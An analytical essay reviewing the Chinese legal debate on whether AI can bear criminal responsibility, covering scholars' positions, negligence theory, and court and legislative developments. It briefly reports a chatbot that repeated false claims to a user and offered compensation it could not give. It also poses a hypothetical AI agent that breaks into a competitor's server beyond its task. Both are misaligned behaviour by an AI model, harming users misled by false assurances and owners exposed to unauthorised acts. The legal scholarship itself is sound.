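Pi wrote in 2022 that most scholars rejected legal personality for AI, but he was a party to the dispute, and nobody seems to have published an independent count. His remark also concerns more than criminal law, because legal personality is the standing to hold rights and duties of any kind. A lawyer could refuse it to every system now in use without deciding what a court should do with a strong AI.

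The closest thing to a survey is in Yu Chong's 2019 article, which sorts the criminal-law literature into three camps. The affirmative camp includes Liu Xianquan and Hu Hejia; Ma Zhiguo and Tian Xiaochu, who placed AI somewhere between a human being and an organisation; and Wu Bo and Yu Xiaohai, who wanted a special set of penalties for it. For the negative camp, Yu cites an article by Huang Jingping and others for the argument that even a robot with a complete mind would have no free will, because people gave it its ability to know and decide. Gao Mingxuan and Wang Hong, in the middle camp, thought strong AI was so distant that lawyers should discuss only the crimes that arise from AI as a tool or a product.

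Yu rejects machine responsibility but names more supporters of it than opponents. He was choosing examples, not surveying the whole field, but the affirmative view is unlikely to have been marginal at that point. Any count also depends on the question asked, because Gao and Wang, in the middle camp, count as opponents under current law but as undecided about strong AI.

The later papers clearly lean towards the negative view. Two pairs of authors rejected machine responsibility in 2020, and Zhen Hang and another pair did so in 2024. Defences of it by anyone other than Liu Xianquan are harder to find. This fits Pi's remark, although a handful of papers is too few to represent the profession. The opponents also seem to have thought they had not settled the question, since they were still writing refutations six years after the debate began.

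### The later opponents' reasons

Feng Wenjie and Li Yongsheng (2020), in *AI刑事责任主体否定论的法理与哲理证成* ("A legal and philosophical proof of the negative view"), argue that earlier opponents on their own side had neglected the specific situation the affirmative camp was discussing, so their criticism lacked force. Feng and Li therefore deny responsibility to strong AI as well as weak. They argue that both are mechanical products that run on electricity and that people can control, and that people should use them as tools for free and full human development. They accuse the affirmative camp of having a mechanical idea of what a person is.

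AI's dependence on electricity proves little, since people depend on food. The point about control matters more, but Liu defines strong AI by its independence from its programmers, so Feng and Li are describing a different kind of machine. Their remaining argument is about the purpose of law. If law exists to serve human beings, a legislature may refuse to recognise a machine as an offender, whatever the machine can do. That position is coherent, but someone who does not share its values has no reason to accept it.

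Lu Yu and Deng Wendi (2020), in *人工智能刑事责任主体否定* ("The negation of AI as a subject of criminal responsibility"), reject criminal responsibility for AI on grounds of qualification, act and punishment. Most of the debate had been about qualification and punishment. The act raises a separate difficulty, because criminal law does not count every movement as an act. A man who falls downstairs onto someone has not committed an assault, and a lawyer might argue that a machine's movements are likewise never acts in the legal sense.

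In *强人工智能刑事责任主体资格的否定* ("The negation of strong AI's qualification as a subject of criminal responsibility"), Ren Yanjun and Nie Ran (2024) ordered their arguments so that each could hold even if the one before it failed. They first argue that strong AI is unlikely to arrive because the scientific and philosophical obstacles are so great. If it did arrive, they argue, its ability to recognise and control its conduct would have no meaning in criminal law. Punishing it would achieve neither retribution nor prevention. Finally, they argue that criminal law is centred on human beings and should therefore exclude strong AI.

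The steps are not fully independent. A machine that understood what it was doing and could refrain would seem to have just what the law requires of a human defendant. Denying that its abilities have legal meaning takes a further reason, and the obvious one is that the machine is not human. If that is the reason, the second step depends on the fourth. The point about prevention works without the other steps only if nothing could deter a strong AI.

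Writers outside criminal law were divided over the same choice of values. In *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析* ("An ontological analysis of generative AI's qualification as a subject"), Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi (2025) criticised both sides for weighing usefulness against technical reality without asking what makes anything a subject. Drawing on the history of ideas, they reserved personal dignity and responsibility for human beings. The article *有限理性存在者* ("Beings of limited rationality", 2024) instead proposed several levels of rights-holder for intelligent robots, set according to human dignity and legal need.

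### The charge that the question is false

Liu Yanhong rejected machine responsibility and did not think the question worth discussing. In 2019, Liu accused AI law scholars of stretching the concept of AI, inventing problems and writing policy proposals instead of legal doctrine.

The complaint about concepts concerns the difference between automation, where a machine repeats a process, and autonomy, where it makes its own choices. China has had cash machines since 1987, and Liu Yanhong found it absurd that leading journals now discussed withdrawals with stolen cards as an AI topic. In 2015 a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Germany killed a worker, and jurists began to write about a robot murder. Liu Yanhong answered that the worker had triggered an automatic routine in an ordinary machine, so the jurists' reasoning would also make an accident with a farm tractor an AI case.

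As part of the complaint about doctrine, Liu Yanhong criticises the proposed penalties. Service centres delete data, modify programs and scrap devices every day without asking whether the device has committed a crime, and the only justification they need is that the repair works. Liu Yanhong concludes that such measures carry no condemnation and cannot be punishments. But the same measure can be a punishment in one setting and not in another. The state confines people in quarantine as well as in prison, and prison is still a punishment. The argument therefore depends on Liu Yanhong's further claim that a machine feels no pain, which Ye had also made.

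A more damaging objection is that technical rules for developers and users could bring about the same deletions without criminal law. Chinese lawyers, like those elsewhere, regard criminal punishment as a last resort, so a supporter of machine responsibility has to explain why such rules would not be enough.

Yu Chong's objection was milder than Liu Yanhong's. Liu held that AI had not challenged the basic theory of law and that lawyers only had to apply what they knew to new situations. Yu thought AI did disturb criminal law, because a machine's decisions come between a person's conduct and the harm, which makes causation and fault hard to prove. Yu objected that giving the machine legal status avoids this difficulty and lets lawyers punish a system whose data and algorithms they have not examined.

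Yu proposed criminal compliance instead, under which companies build crime prevention into their management and the law rewards them for it. A developer that knew of unlawful conduct, could have prevented the harm and did nothing might be guilty by omission. One that had carried out an effective compliance plan would not be to blame. Yu cites Pi for the idea of controlling safety throughout research, supply and use. Yu also cites the existing offence of refusing to perform duties of network security management as a model of how the law can push companies to act.

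Liu Renwen replied to Liu Yanhong in a symposium paper that Waseda University's comparative law journal published in Japanese. He insists that the criminal risk of AI is a "true question" and cites as evidence the Volkswagen death, the Uber crash, and a 2016 crash in which a Tesla mistook the bright side of a lorry for part of the sky. He also cites a Chinese case in which a platform used AI to defeat the picture tests that websites use to block automated programs, and so illegally obtained citizens' personal information.

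These cases show that AI can do harm and help people commit crimes, which Liu Yanhong had not denied. None involves a machine with a will, so they do not show that lawyers should be debating whether to convict one. Liu Renwen argues more convincingly that when existing doctrine cannot deal with a new kind of harm, scholars have to help the legislature write new rules, and that this work cannot be dismissed as mere policy. Punishing a careful developer for harm that nobody could specifically foresee would breach the principle that people answer only for their own blameworthy acts. This leaves a gap in responsibility that lawyers can investigate without believing in strong AI.

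Liu Renwen then declined to fill the gap by holding the machine criminally responsible. Liu argued that the capacity to recognise and control one's conduct is necessary for criminal responsibility but not sufficient. Liu's alternative, an order to remove the danger, draws on Huang Yunbo's proposal for a "social defence" against technology.

According to Liu Renwen, Liu Xianquan published a reply to his opponents in the fifth 2019 issue of *Faxue Pinglun* (Law Review). Liu Yanhong's attack appeared in another journal's fifth issue that year, so Liu Xianquan was probably not answering it. He compares robots with companies to answer people who deny that a robot could bear criminal liability. He had already offered his wager in response to the charge that the question is a false one.

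Research continued despite the charge. In *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學* ("How law journals respond to digital law"), Sun Jianwei (2026) describes digital law as one of the fastest-growing legal disciplines in China and notes that its scholars still often hear that their work is anti-intellectual or imaginary.

### What remains of the affirmative view

Song Jianing and Guo Dawei (2024) argued that strong AI could bear criminal liability in *论强人工智能体的刑事责任主体资格* ("On the qualification of strong AI agents as subjects of criminal responsibility"), published in the journal of Hengyang Normal University. They asked lawyers to give up anthropocentrism, the assumption that only human beings count, and argued that punishment could deter and educate a strong AI.

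Song and Guo challenge anthropocentrism, the part of the case against liability that opponents rely on most and defend least. But they also ask the reader to accept that strong AI already has some consciousness and legal personality. Liu Xianquan does not go so far, since he still classed ChatGPT as weak AI that year. And because legislatures confer legal personality, it cannot serve as a fact from which criminal responsibility follows.

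Liu still distinguishes ordinary, weak and strong AI in his 2025 article *人工智能时代公民隐私权的刑法保护* ("The criminal-law protection of citizens' privacy in the age of AI"). Ordinary AI produces new private material, such as profiles of users' behaviour. Weak AI, in which he includes today's generative systems, can identify someone by combining many harmless details. Strong AI might process information so well that it would be unclear whether privacy could survive.

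That article presents strong AI as a threat to privacy, but its proposals apply to people and companies. Liu wants a separate crime of infringing privacy and clearer standards for when platforms and technology providers are negligent in their management. His 2026 article *人工智能时代滥用技术优势交易行为的刑法规制* ("Criminal regulation of trading that abuses technological advantage in the age of AI") also concerns the intent of human traders. Under its proposal, a court would first look for objectively abnormal trading and then examine the technology for signs of the trader's intent. Liu has not withdrawn the affirmative view, and in 2024 he offered a new Kantian argument for it. But for the harms that Chinese courts might actually face, he and his opponents are now both working out how to judge the people behind the system.

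### Wu Yisen's actor without responsibility

In *人工智能自主决策介入结果发生的因果流程的刑事归责* ("Criminal attribution where autonomous AI decisions intervene in the causal process"), Yu Runzhi (2024) treats the question of how to attribute harm in such cases as the only proper problem for criminal lawyers. Yu argues that an autonomous decision does not break the legal link between a person's conduct and the harm. A court would have to establish afterwards how the person's conduct contributed to the harmful decision, but it would not have to explain the whole model.

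In 2025, Wu Yisen drew on both sides. Wu argued that treating AI as a mere tool understates its autonomy, while treating it as a responsible subject requires capacities, and nobody can say when AI will have them. Wu therefore separates performing an act from being responsible for it, which lawyers usually treat as one thing. If an adult sends a five-year-old to put poison in someone's cup, for example, the child performs the act, but the adult is guilty of the killing.

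An AI could likewise be an acting party without being responsible. Wu relies on the social theory of action, under which conduct counts as an act based on its social significance and not just on whether a human body moved. A machine's conduct would qualify if the machine had autonomous awareness at the time and the conduct had a social meaning equivalent to that of something a person might do. The court would then apply the rules on participation in crime to decide what each person behind the machine is liable for.

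Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to collect a competitor's prices and the agent breaks into the competitor's server. If the agent is only a tool, the manager seems to have committed the break-in using software. Under Wu's approach, a court could ask whether the agent went beyond the common plan, as it would with a human accomplice, and whether the manager failed to supervise it. Both questions are useful, and existing doctrine already helps answer them.

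The weakness is the requirement of awareness, because a court would find it as hard to decide when a machine had become aware enough to act as when it had become responsible. Wu also says that the parties behind AI must bear vicarious liability because legislation has not recognised AI as responsible. If that meant convicting a careful developer for what the agent did, it would conflict with the principle of personal blame that Liu Renwen defends. The rules on supervision and on exceeding a common plan could prevent such convictions, but then some harms would again have no offender.

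### Zhou Guangquan and the control of risk

Zhou Guangquan (2026), a professor at Tsinghua University, leaves the machine's status aside in *人工智能时代的过失犯论* ("The theory of negligence in the era of artificial intelligence"). Zhou starts from the premise that using AI technology always involves people, so negligence law has to deal with a mixture of human and machine. A strong AI acting alone would fall outside this premise, so the argument does not refute Liu Xianquan.

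Zhou's theory centres on whether the people who design the program and make the product can control the risk. They must first gather information about the risk, then use it to prepare, in advance, a reasonable and systematic plan for removing the risk, judged by the technology of the time. A defendant who did this has met the duty to avoid the harm.

Foreseeability still matters, because people cannot prepare for a danger they have no idea of. Zhou requires foresight of a low-level danger, less certain than the traditional kind and hard to link to a particular event. Vague unease about the technology is not enough, but Zhou rejects the demand that a defendant should have foreseen the harm quite specifically, which would often be impossible with a learning system. To avoid making too many people liable, Zhou accepts that some risks are permissible and that people may normally rely on others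 to do their part.

Like Pi, Zhou places responsibility on the makers, connects it with control over the risk, and rejects vague unease as a basis for guilt. But Pi wanted a new offence, partly because particular crashes are so hard to foresee, whereas Zhou adjusts the theory of negligence to deal with them.

In the night-time crash, a designer who knew that cameras sometimes fail in glare would not escape liability under Zhou's theory merely because nobody could have predicted this pedestrian's death. The court would ask what the designer had found out about glare and what plan existed for dealing with it. Pi would ask something similar about the producer, including its conduct after the sale. Zhou's theory takes account of the technology of the time, so Zhou might excuse more than Pi would for a known weakness like this one.

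The resemblance does not show that Pi influenced Zhou, because other scholars had been working on the maker's liability for years. Huang Chenchen (2020), in *论人工智能缺陷产品生产者的刑事责任* ("On the criminal responsibility of producers of defective AI products"), had already argued that because producers control their products through servers and networks, they have a duty to act after the sale, including by disabling or repairing the products remotely. Huang would excuse a producer when current technology could not have revealed the defect, or when users ignored the producer's warnings.

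### Courts and legislation

No Chinese statute makes an AI an offender, and no Chinese court appears to have convicted one. A guide to Chinese AI law, *The People's Republic of China* (2024), described criminal legislation on AI as not yet formed. In 2025, Wu Yisen wrote that legislation still had not recognised AI as a subject of criminal responsibility.

A civil court has held that an AI has no standing as a civil subject and cannot declare an intention in law. According to 浙江法治报 (2026), a legal newspaper in Zhejiang, a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot in June 2025 about applying to a university. The chatbot described a campus inaccurately, repeated the description when Liang objected, and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. After Liang supplied the university's own admissions information, the chatbot said its description was wrong and suggested suing. Liang sued the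 company behind the chatbot for 9,999 yuan. The court held that the promise was therefore not the chatbot's own, and that it was not the company's either, because something without civil standing cannot act as the company's messenger or agent.

The ruling bears on Liu Renwen's argument that companies had standing in civil law before criminal law recognised them, since AI does not yet have standing even in civil law. The ruling does not decide any question of criminal law.

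In June 2026 Wang Jiangqiao, a member of the adjudication committee of the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, outlined "layered liability" for harm caused by AI-powered robots. Yonnex Li (2026) reports in *Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms* that Wang also discussed disputes over data ownership and trade secrets as companies put robots into factories and warehouses. That setting suggests, but does not establish, that Wang meant civil liability. The outline is not a statute or a judgment, and it gives no reason to think that Hangzhou courts would try a robot for a crime.

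Judges have more pressing difficulties with the people who develop and use AI. *涉人工智能案件的审判难点及应对思路* ("Difficulties in trying cases involving AI and ways to address them"), a study of 220 Chinese rulings, found that courts were unclear about the duties of care that developers and users owe, and recommended a flexible standard. The other main problems it lists include ownership of AI-generated works and employers who reassign staff to push them out.

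*中國人工智能立法* ("AI legislation in China", 2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, says that China has committed to more research on AI legislation and to drafting a law. Scholars have already written drafts, including one led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that these drafts have no legal effect and that China has so far regulated AI largely through administrative measures on particular technologies. The legislature would have to amend the Criminal Law to make a machine an offender, as it did for organisations in 1997.
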